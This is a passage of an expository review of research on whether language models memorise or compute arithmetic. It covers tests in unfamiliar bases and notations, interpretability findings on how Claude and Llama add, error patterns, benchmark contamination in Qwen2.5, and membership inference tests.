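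Repetition helped less with multiplication in base seven, where an average of 40% of problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts. For a model with seven billion parameters, the unsolved share rose from 6% for three-digit numbers to 74% for four-digit ones. These problems require more work as they become less familiar, so it is again hard to separate the two causes.

### Rare practice and slow people

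Base nine is rare in training text but not absent, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They define their altered tasks only as departures from the usual conditions. GPT-4's training data probably included a few examples of carrying at nine, so its correct answers don't show that it could apply a rule without training on examples of it.

The problem is worse for later models because Wu and colleagues published their test sums, prompts and model replies, and any developer can generate millions of base-nine sums for training. A newer model may therefore do well in base nine because it has had more practice.

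Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people also slow down in unfamiliar bases, but suggest that people would do as well in them as in base ten if they had enough time to work and revise. They did not test this hypothesis on people. Nguyen and colleagues' results make the comparison with people more apt, because their models also improved when they worked for longer.

Someone who has added in base ten for years, and can also add slowly in base nine, has both a practised routine and a more general method. A gap in accuracy between the bases is evidence of the routine, but it doesn't show that the general method is missing. Wu and colleagues similarly concluded that reciting and reasoning can coexist, because they found that models better at the usual version of a task also tended to be better at the altered one.

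### A number withheld from training

*Nothing from Something* also describes models that learned arithmetic from problems in which zero was never an operand or the whole answer. Each of the 10,000 training problems had two to four single digits to add or subtract, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. The models had seen the symbol 0 only as the last digit of answers like 10. Every test problem had zero as an operand or as the whole answer, as in 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 or 3 − 3 = 0. The test problems were no longer than the training problems, and adding zero is the easiest kind of addition.

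The main models were the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Some were first trained on English text from the version of OpenWebText with most numerals rewritten as words, such as "one hundred percent". That text contained number words, probably including "zero", but almost no written arithmetic.

All the models learned to solve problems like those in training, but none could solve problems with zero, whether or not they had learned English first. Accuracy on the zero problems did not improve over 50,000 training steps. Two existing models with a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, also failed. Their earlier training data had included ordinary arithmetic, so the researchers gave them new symbols for every digit and sign.

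Including a few problems with zero in the training data greatly improved accuracy on such problems. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems contained zero, the GPT-2-sized model trained on English first got more than 60% of the problems with zero right. With 1,024, it got more than 90% right. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer of these examples than the same network without English to reach the same accuracy (95% confidence interval: 41% to 56%).

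The researchers then withheld each of the other digits in turn from the model that knew English. It could generalise to them without any examples, but its accuracy was highest for digits in the middle of the range and lowest for zero and nine. In base eight, accuracy was lowest for zero and seven.

The researchers suggest that the model can interpolate but not extrapolate. It has practised with digits on both sides of a withheld 5, but on only one side of zero. In the model's internal representations, a withheld 4 or 5 also closely resembled more digits than 0 or 9 did, which supports this explanation. Carrying may make nine harder, but it can't explain the failure on zero.

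Zero is thus below the training range, so extra work can't explain the failure. The test was still demanding, because no training problem showed what happens when zero is added to something. A model would have had to infer this from the symbol's use in numbers like 10. People were also slow to take this step. The Babylonians used a symbol to mark an empty place in a number long before the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta formally defined zero as a number in 628.

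### The same sums in other notation

Changing only the notation keeps the rules of base ten. As Wu and colleagues note, a model can get around a superficial change by translating the problem back into its usual form. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five additions of three- to five-digit numbers. Each prompt listed new symbols for the digits and signs, then gave a sum written in them. In one version, "34825 + 6071 =" became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The researchers collected 50 replies from each model for every kind of symbol. The table gives the percentage of replies with the correct sum.

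| New symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Unrelated words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Words forming a statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Words requesting a longer text | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| Words asking for a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

The scores for GPT-4o and R1 are identical in four of the five rows, which could be a copying error. Even so, all four models did well with meaningless symbols, so they didn't need familiar digits to add. Because the symbols are equally new in every row and the sums are the same, the lower scores further down must come from the words' meanings rather than the new notation. De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that language models have no genuine reasoning ability, but that is hard to reconcile with o1, which never scored below 94%.

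Models have more trouble with number words when they have to answer immediately. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model got the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits, and the prompt included one solved example in the same format.

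Median accuracy was 87.4% with numerals, 36.4% with numbers written as English words, 17.9% with Spanish words and 6.8% with Italian words. The numbers and the rule were the same in all four formats, but models had to interpret the words as well as add, so part of the drop may be due to this extra step, as with converting between bases.

To predict which problems a model would get right, the researchers looked at its circuit for arithmetic in numerals, meaning the internal units that contribute most to its answers. They estimated each unit's contribution to the model's preference between its answers to problems like 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and kept the top 1%. They did the same for each language and measured the overlap between two sets of units, $A$ and $B$, by

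$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The average overlap with the numeral circuit was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, and the languages ranked in the same order on accuracy. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.145 share about a quarter of their units. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.75 in English and 0.58 in Spanish. The correlation of 0.47 in Italian was not statistically significant.

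The same measure also predicted success on individual problems. When a worded problem barely engaged the numeral circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. Strong engagement made a correct answer more likely but did not guarantee one. In a closer test on Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success about as well as circuit engagement did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian. Engagement still added information that uncertainty lacked. De Varda and colleagues identified which units the formats share, but did not determine what those units calculate.

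## How models compute short sums

De Varda and colleagues found which units a model uses for arithmetic, but not what those units calculate. Closer studies can help show whether a right answer to an easy sum comes from memory. If a model has stored 36 + 59 = 95 as a fact, something inside it should respond to that pair of numbers and produce 95 directly. If it calculates the answer, it should produce intermediate results, and changing one should change the answer in a predictable way.

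### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company released in October 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Neurons are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute network to imitate them using 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. To see what a feature does when the model adds, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

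They found two paths from the question to the answer:

- One path estimates the size of the result. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

One path gives an estimate of the sum, 92, and the other gives its last digit, 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path is enough alone, and neither carries a 1 the way children are taught to. The estimate makes carrying unnecessary, provided it is less than 5 away from the true sum.

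The model relies partly on memory. The feature that links 6 and 9 to a final 5 works like one entry in a table of one-digit sums, which Lindsey and colleagues say the model has memorised.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced the model's computation in this longer conversation and found the same two paths behind the answer. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of whether it remembered or calculated an answer.

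The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contains no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period of about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active before the year in a citation to volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal founded in 1960, where the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Addition of the last digits explains that change, but recall of a stored citation would not.

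This evidence is detailed but covers only a few examples. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present the successes. The traces also come from the substitute network, which imitates the model imperfectly. Experiments that change the original model's output, such as the one with the citation, are therefore stronger evidence than the traces alone.

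### Narrow rules in Llama 3

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger set of problems, mainly in Meta's Llama3-8B. They used all four operations on integers from 0 to 300 and kept only problems whose answer is a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one step.

To find which parts of a language model contribute to its answer, researchers gave it a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced the output of one component with that component's output for another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this moves the model's answer away from 158 and towards 38, the component contributes to the answer. They found that a few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign, which is the last token of the problem. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer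 at that position.

The researchers measured how much of the model's behaviour a set of components $c$ accounts for by

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $NL$ is the model's score for the right answer divided by its score for the top-ranked answer. $M$ is the whole model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component fixed at its average output. The components that Nikankin and colleagues found scored 0.96, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for a high score. They describe the 0.96 as 96% of the model's performance, but they measured it only on problems that the model got right. It also measures how close the right answer's score is to the top score, not how often the model answers correctly.

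Most of the important neurons follow a narrow rule, which the researchers call a heuristic:

| Kind of rule | Example of a neuron |
|---|---|
| Range | Responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | Responds to subtractions with a result divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | Responds to additions with a 6 in the tens place of the result |
| Equal numbers | Responds when a number is subtracted from itself, and favours the answer 0 |

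The first of these neurons responds to 226 − 68 and slightly raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180. Other neurons raise the scores of other sets of answers, and the model outputs 158 because it has the highest total score.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one rule. The test was fairly loose. If a rule covers 1,000 problems, for example, a neuron matches it when at least 600 of them are among the 1,000 problems that activate the neuron most. They also drew up the list of rules by looking at neurons, so they may have missed patterns that people don't easily recognise.

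The researchers got stronger evidence by disabling neurons. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. Accuracy stayed above zero because several rules support each answer. When the researchers disabled neurons from all the rules that apply to a problem, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

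The model got 97% of the additions right, and its errors also fit this account. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more applicable rules on average, but those rules gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The errors therefore seem to come from rules that respond weakly or not at all, rather than from a shortage of rules.

Llama3-8B had enough room to store the sums instead, since by the estimate given earlier, a table of all three-digit sums would take up only about 0.03% of its parameters. Training still seems to have favoured rules, much as Maltoni and Ferrara's small model learned addition faster than it learned random answers. Nikankin and colleagues also found no sign that the rules replaced an earlier method. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules already produced most of the right answers at 23,000 training steps, the earliest point studied.

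Claude and Llama share some of these parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that respond to the last digit of a sum, as the features in Claude do. It also reports neurons that respond to the tens digit and to whether the sum is odd or even.

### Number circles

Many models represent numbers internally as positions on circles, which suits rules about remainders. On a circle with ten equally spaced marks, counting past 9 leads back to 0. The numbers 5, 15 and 95 therefore land on the same mark, which gives their last digit. In general, a circle of period $T$ puts the number $n$ at the angle $2\pi n/T$. Several circles with different periods can together identify a number that no single circle can.

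*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in Llama-3.1-8B. It traced addition on these circles to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in a single layer. The model uses the same neurons for questions such as "what month is six months after August?" August is month 8, so the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

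To test this, the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, and the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction made it answer 14 to an unrelated sum. When they copied the state from month questions that the model gets wrong, such as twenty months after October, the model gave the right sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month, so a wrong final answer does not show that the addition failed.

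All six periods suit base ten rather than base nine. This may be one reason models use base ten even when asked to add in another base, although Feucht and colleagues did not test that.

### Evidence from wrong products

A model's errors provide evidence that doesn't depend on methods for looking inside it. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right on the multiplication test by Bolton and colleagues, which included all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers. When it got the tens digit wrong, its digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time.

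Recall of stored products would not predict this. Suppose a model looks up 47 × 38 = 1786 in a memorised table and retrieves a neighbouring entry by mistake:

| Product | Result | Tens digit |
|---|---|---|
| 47 × 38 (correct) | 1786 | 8, even |
| 46 × 38 | 1748 | 4, even |
| 48 × 38 | 1824 | 2, even |
| 47 × 37 | 1739 | 3, odd |
| 47 × 39 | 1833 | 3, odd |

Only two of the four neighbours have an even tens digit, as we would expect by chance. But all four are within about 3% of the right answer, so the small average error of Qwen's wrong answers (1.1%) is much weaker evidence against recall.

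A partial calculation explains the pattern better. Whether the tens digit of a product is odd or even depends only on the remainders of the two numbers after division by 20. For 47 and 38 these are 7 and 18, and 7 × 18 = 126, which leaves a remainder of 6. The product must end in 06, 26, 46, 66 or 86, all of which have an even tens digit. There are only 400 pairs of remainders to learn, whereas the exact tens digit depends on both digits of both numbers. A model that had learned whether the tens digit is odd or even, but not how to find the exact digit, would make errors like Qwen's.

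Bolton and colleagues likewise suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than its exact value, but they have not looked inside the model to check. The effect also varies between models. Qwen3.5-0.8B got more products right than its larger relative (60.8%), but only 69.5% of its wrong tens digits had the correct parity. Llama-3.2-3B showed no effect, although a larger Llama model has a circle of period 20.

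Models can also be much better at one end of a product than the other. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, ran each problem many times with random parts of the network switched off, and measured the model's average confidence in the correct digit. For products of two five-digit numbers, the results were:

| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with all earlier digits supplied |
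|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

A model recalling a stored product would get the first and last digits together, so this gap is also evidence against recall. The researchers think the models round the numbers before multiplying. For 592 × 392, rounding gives 600 × 400 = 240,000, which has the same first digit as the correct answer, 232,064.

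The poor performance on the last digit is more surprising, because computing that digit takes only 2 × 2 = 4. But when the Llama models reached the sixth digit of this product, they most often ended the answer. The error may be in the number of digits rather than in 2 × 2. Supplying the first five digits would partly fix that, which could explain some of the improvement in the last column. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models estimate the size of a product than that they can't compute its last digit.

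### Stored parts and calculated answers

One experiment seems to favour memorisation. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed parts of OLMo-2 7B's weights that matter little for most text but help the model recite particular passages. They then measured how much of its original performance remained:

| Task | Performance kept |
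|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems or may calculate with weights that have few other uses.

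The second explanation fits the evidence from Llama better. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is useless for most text, so this kind of edit might well remove it, even though it doesn't store any particular sum. The edit identifies weights with narrow uses, which both stored passages and narrow rules depend on.

The division between "memorised" and "computed" works for the answer to a particular problem, but not for the method that produces it, which can combine the two. Claude computed 36 + 59 using a memorised fact about 6 and 9, and the column method that children learn also relies on memorised one-digit sums. The division hardly applies to a sum like 6 + 9 itself, because the stored fact is most of the answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes addition in language models as several parallel computations, each ambiguous alone, that together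 point to one answer.

This undermines the assumption behind MATH 401 that right answers to easy questions may be stored. But it gives little support to the view that a model that calculates short sums also has a method for long ones. Stored results for single columns of digits work for sums of any length if the model carries correctly, whereas a rule about results between 150 and 180 applies only in that range.

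### What partial rules predict for longer sums

Claude's two paths would not be enough for a twelve-digit sum, because the estimate would have to be within 5 of a number around a trillion. A model could instead use such rules on one digit or group of digits at a time. It would then have to compute any carry from the digits further to the right before writing that part of the answer.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look only one digit ahead when they add. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there must be a carry into the hundreds and the answer starts with 4. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the last digits. A model that looks only one digit ahead has to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

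Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B had trouble with just these cases. Llama-3, which writes three digits at a time, had the same trouble with six-digit sums when a carry started two places below the first group. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. But the calculation treats all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 occurs 10% of the time, so a model that guesses in those cases should be right 95% of the time. Three of the four scores exceed 95%, so the models may get a little information from further ahead.

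The rule also predicts how accuracy should fall as numbers get longer. If each column after the last has a 10% chance of adding up to 9, and the model guesses right half the time, its chance of getting a whole $n$-digit sum right is about

$$0.95^{\,n-1}.$$

That gives an accuracy of 90% for three digits, 57% for twelve and 0.6% for a hundred. Accuracy falls smoothly, with no sudden drop at the limit of the training range. Difficulty also depends on the particular digits. A short sum with several columns that add up to 9 should be harder than a long sum with none, even if both are equally new to the model.

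When a sum has more than two numbers, the carry can be larger, and looking one digit ahead is less likely to be enough to determine it. Baeumel and colleagues predicted 88% accuracy on the first digit for four numbers. The models' accuracy stayed close to the predictions as the sums got longer, but was somewhat lower than predicted for eight to eleven numbers. The researchers suspect that such long sums are rare in training data, but they did not test this.

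Limited lookahead predicts a smooth decline, so it can't explain why fine-tuned models fail suddenly just beyond their training range. Barman and colleagues point out that lengthening the numbers tests both whether a model can represent a longer number and whether it can apply the addition procedure to it. A model could still add digits correctly but fail on a longer sum because it no longer pairs the right digits.

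## Qwen2.5 and the problem of secret training data

Alibaba published the parameters of its 2024 Qwen2.5 models but not the text it trained them on. Outsiders therefore can't search that text for a test sum, as OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data, or count the similar sums in it. The same is true of most widely used models. To judge whether a sum is in-domain or out-of-domain for such a model, researchers have to rely on what its developer discloses, how the model behaves, or another model whose training data are public.

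### What developers add to web text

The sums that people put on web pages are a poor guide to the sums in a model's training data. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training set of 18 trillion tokens, with shopping, social media and entertainment pages reduced in favour of science and technology. Alibaba also added mathematics written by its earlier models. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a mathematical corpus of over a trillion tokens, including new questions and answers written by a Qwen2 model. Neither report states how many plain sums the data contains or how long the numbers in them are.

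The Allen Institute for AI has been more specific about OLMo 2's training data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) discloses 11 million tokens of generated calculations, such as 77 * 14 = 1078, paired with a variety of prompts. The developers report that these calculations greatly reduced the model's arithmetic mistakes within longer solutions. If each calculation and its prompt take 20 to 50 tokens, the collection holds between 220,000 and 550,000 calculations, enough to include all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers many times over. It makes up only about 0.02% of the 50 billion tokens in the last stage of pretraining for the seven-billion-parameter model.

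Developers have a good reason to add such data, because practice at arithmetic can make small models better at word problems. Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025), in *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, used a method based on *Goat* to generate nearly 1.3 million calculations with numbers of up to seven digits. They trained small models on these calculations first and then on word problems. For Google's FlanT5-Large, training on the calculations first raised accuracy on one set of simple word problems from 45.0% to 73.3%. Adding the calculations to a general fine-tuning mixture of about a million examples also helped. A company can therefore add calculations at any stage of training and generate them at almost no cost.

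Companies also update the models they host. Yuan and colleagues noted that OpenAI had improved ChatGPT's mathematics before they tested it, but they could not find out what OpenAI had added. Some hosted models have a date in their names, such as Alibaba's qwen-turbo-2024-11-01, so researchers can record which version they tested, but they still can't tell what it was trained on.

### Finishing a question from its first words

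A model that has stored a test question may be able to complete it from its opening words. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used this to check Qwen2.5 for contamination. (They are a different group from the Wu and colleagues who tested models in base nine.) One question in MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems, is about writing $2^{24}$ as a whole number raised to a whole-number power, and asks how many different exponents above 1 would work. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question and correctly answered 7. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question and answered that one.

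The researchers repeated this with whole benchmarks. The table gives the results when they showed each model the first 60% of every question. "Text" is the percentage of questions the model completed word for word, and "answer" is the percentage where its continuation contained the right answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, text | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answer | Llama-3.1-8B, text | Llama-3.1-8B, answer |
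|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 43.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0 | 1.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

AMC and AIME are American school competitions. The last two rows contain questions from after Qwen2.5's release, and the model could not complete any of them. Contamination is by far the best explanation for how the model could reproduce the exact wording of more than half the questions in MATH-500, since skill at mathematics doesn't explain it.

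The answers are weaker evidence than the text. Llama-3.1-8B got only 1.6% of MATH-500 right even when it saw the whole questions, so we can't infer much about its memory from its low score on partial ones. The version that Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions got 43.6% right with whole questions and 15.0% when it saw only the first 60% of each. Either some of the questions are in Llama's training data too, or a model can sometimes guess the answer without the ending. The AIME 2024 results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are harder to explain by guessing. It got four of the 30 questions right when it saw them in full, and also four when it saw only the first 40% of each.

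A model can also complete some questions it has never seen if it is given enough of the text. When shown the first 80% of each of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the endings of five and Llama reproduced the endings of three. The last few words of a competition question are often a standard phrase, so the test is more reliable when the model is shown less of the question.

Alibaba had tried to prevent contamination. Yang and colleagues report that they removed training text that shared a run of 13 words or symbols with questions from benchmarks such as MATH, the source of MATH-500. To avoid removing text that only shared a common expression, they also required the longest shared sequence to exceed 60%. For example, they removed a question about the remainder when 1 + 2 + ... + 10 is divided by 8, because a test question differed only in dividing by 9. The completion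 results suggest that many questions got through anyway, perhaps in other corpora or inside longer documents. A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore not enough to show that a benchmark is clean.

Such a filter would not catch short sums. Even with one token per digit, 347+285=632 has only 11 tokens, so it can't contain a 13-token match.

### When a failed completion proves little

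*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeats the completion test with similar results and calls it "high-precision but not exhaustive". A model that completes many questions has almost certainly seen them, but a model that completes none may still have seen them. This may be the case for MinervaMath, which *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) counts as contaminated for Qwen models, although Wu and colleagues found almost no exact completions.

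Later training can also hide the signs of contamination. Wu and colleagues tested Alibaba's newer Qwen3 models before and after fine-tuning. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the 14-billion-parameter base model reproduced the rest in 43.6% of cases, compared with 7.4% for the fine-tuned version. On AMC the share fell from 48.2% to zero. Fine-tuning changed how the model responds to a partial question, without removing the questions from its pretraining data. Companies often give outsiders access only to the fine-tuned version, which makes contamination harder to detect.

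Completion tests can reveal that a model has memorised a word problem, but they are of little use for detecting whether it has been trained on addition. A question in MATH-500 has a distinctive opening and only one correct continuation, whereas "347 +" could continue with any number. Training on a thousand sums that begin this way would not make a model favour 285 over other numbers.

### Sums generated afresh

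To get problems that Qwen could not have stored, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions, and called the resulting test RandomCalculation. The building blocks are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build an expression with $i$ steps, the program takes one with $j$ steps and another with $i-1-j$ steps, and joins them with a randomly chosen plus, minus, times or division sign. It produces 1,000 problems for each length from one step to 20. One of the five-step problems is

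$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left( \frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3 \right) + 81^2 = 8586.00036544592.$$

With Alibaba's chat formatting, the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy fell gradually as the number of steps grew. Without the formatting, accuracy was highest at three steps and then declined. Wu and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the models had not memorised the problems. That is reasonable for the long expressions, but we would also expect a decline from a model that has practised each operation and makes occasional mistakes.

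The researchers built the test to explain a puzzling result in reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt problems and makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Earlier studies had found that Qwen improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, while Llama hardly benefited. If Qwen improved because it was strong in mathematics, such rewards should also improve its results on new problems, but not if they were only helping it retrieve stored answers.

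They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of five or ten steps and checked it on 300 others. Since answers with many decimals are almost never exactly right, they gave partial credit:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the right one and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

| Reward during training | Effect on RandomCalculation |
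|---|---|
| For accuracy | Steady improvement, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the original model |
| At random | Unstable training and no reliable improvement |
| For the model's most common wrong answer | Little or no reliable improvement |
| Reversed, so that worse answers earn more | Rapid collapse |

Memorization does not easily explain the improvement with correct rewards, but the reward gives partial credit, so the improvement may overstate the gain in accuracy. In the five-step problem above, a model that left out the middle term would answer $45^2 + 81^2 = 8586$ and earn a reward of 0.9998.

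Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination caused the odd gains on MATH-500. The completion results support this, but the comparison with RandomCalculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two tests differ in subject matter and scoring as well as in contamination. Training could also raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by some 20 points just by getting it used to the chat format, since it started at 50.6% with that format and 72.2% without it. The researchers acknowledge that much of the gain came from this.

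They also offer a mechanism. Their training method stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by 20%. A token that starts at 0.85 can never reach that limit, because 1.2 × 0.85 is 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model is already confident about. This would help the model produce memorised answers, but it would equally strengthen answers it calculates with confidence.

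*Spurious Rewards Paradox* provides more direct evidence for the role of memory. On the benchmarks the paper counts as contaminated, Qwen became much better at completing the text of problems that it got wrong before such training and right afterwards. Llama and OLMo models showed no such change.

### New problems of a familiar kind

The program created all its problems after Qwen2.5 came out, but that alone doesn't make each of them new to the model. There are only about 41,000 one-step problems with whole numbers from 0 to 100, and 45 + 81, for example, was on the web long before 2025. A randomly generated longer problem is almost certainly new because there are so many possibilities. A five-step expression combines six building blocks, and whole numbers alone allow about $10^{15}$ combinations of numbers and signs.

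The item is also out of range only if it is longer than any expression in Qwen's training data, and nobody outside Alibaba knows how long those expressions get. The company could have generated thousands of expressions with 10 or 20 steps for its mathematical corpus. The test also requires only a practised procedure, since textbooks teach the four operations and their order.

In the training experiment, training the model on 700 problems improved its score on 300 others of the same kind that it had not seen. A good score on new problems therefore rules out memorised answers, but not training on similar problems. The generator's code is public, so any developer can now generate millions of similar problems for training.

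Researchers can test extrapolation better when they control which problems are added to the training data. *Nothing from Something* did this with tiny amounts of arithmetic, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) did it within an otherwise ordinary training run. The researchers replaced 0.09% of the training data of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with generated word problems that take at most ten steps to solve. The model improved a great deal on such problems and could also solve some that take 11 steps. Because the researchers had set the ten-step limit, they knew that the 11-step problems were longer than any they had added. With Qwen, nobody can tell whether ten-step expressions are longer than those added to its training data.

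### Testing for membership

Membership tests are another way to find out what a closed model was trained on. These statistical tests use the model's probabilities to estimate whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest version uses the loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$, the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each token of text $x$, which should be lower for text in the training data. Some text is easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on it, so other versions divide the loss by the text's compressed size or subtract a second model's loss on the same text.

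Researchers usually score these tests by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five tests on Pythia models, whose training data are public, and most scores were below 0.6.

Pythia's training data, the Pile, includes DM Mathematics, the collection of machine-generated questions by Saxton and colleagues that TensorFlow also distributes. The tests scored between 0.475 and 0.512 on these questions for the largest Pythia model, so they were no better than chance at recognising generated mathematics that the model had certainly been trained on.

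Duan and colleagues give two main reasons for the poor results. A large model typically sees each text only about once among billions of others, so a single text leaves little trace. And texts outside the training data often overlap heavily with texts in it. In the held-out DM Mathematics questions, 72.8% of seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data.

Some earlier tests had seemed to work much better, but they may have been detecting when a text was written. When Duan and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles in the training data with articles written years later, the best score for the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The test could succeed simply because the later articles covered newer subjects.

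Even a perfect membership test would only establish whether a particular sum was in the training data, not whether similar sums were. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a single token in passages from the training data, and the simplest test no longer detected any of them. They worry that such a test would miss a leak of private information. The problem is worse for arithmetic, because a model that was never trained on 347 + 285 may have been trained on 347 + 286 and a million other sums.

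Later work has improved the tests in some respects:

- Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, got useful results by pooling weak evidence from many passages, so as to judge whole documents or collections. This might reveal that a model had trained on a public file of sums, but an outsider can't apply it to a file that a company generated privately.
- Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled up a stronger test that compares the model with many others trained for the purpose. They applied it to models of up to a billion parameters, and the cost makes it hard to use on much larger ones.
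- Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, ran 18 tests on OLMo 2, with texts from inside and outside the training data matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best average score was 0.68.

GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose training questions are part of OLMo 2's data, is an exception to that average. The better tests averaged 0.88 on GSM8K but only 0.57 on mathematical web pages. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the compression-based test reached 0.99 on GSM8K.

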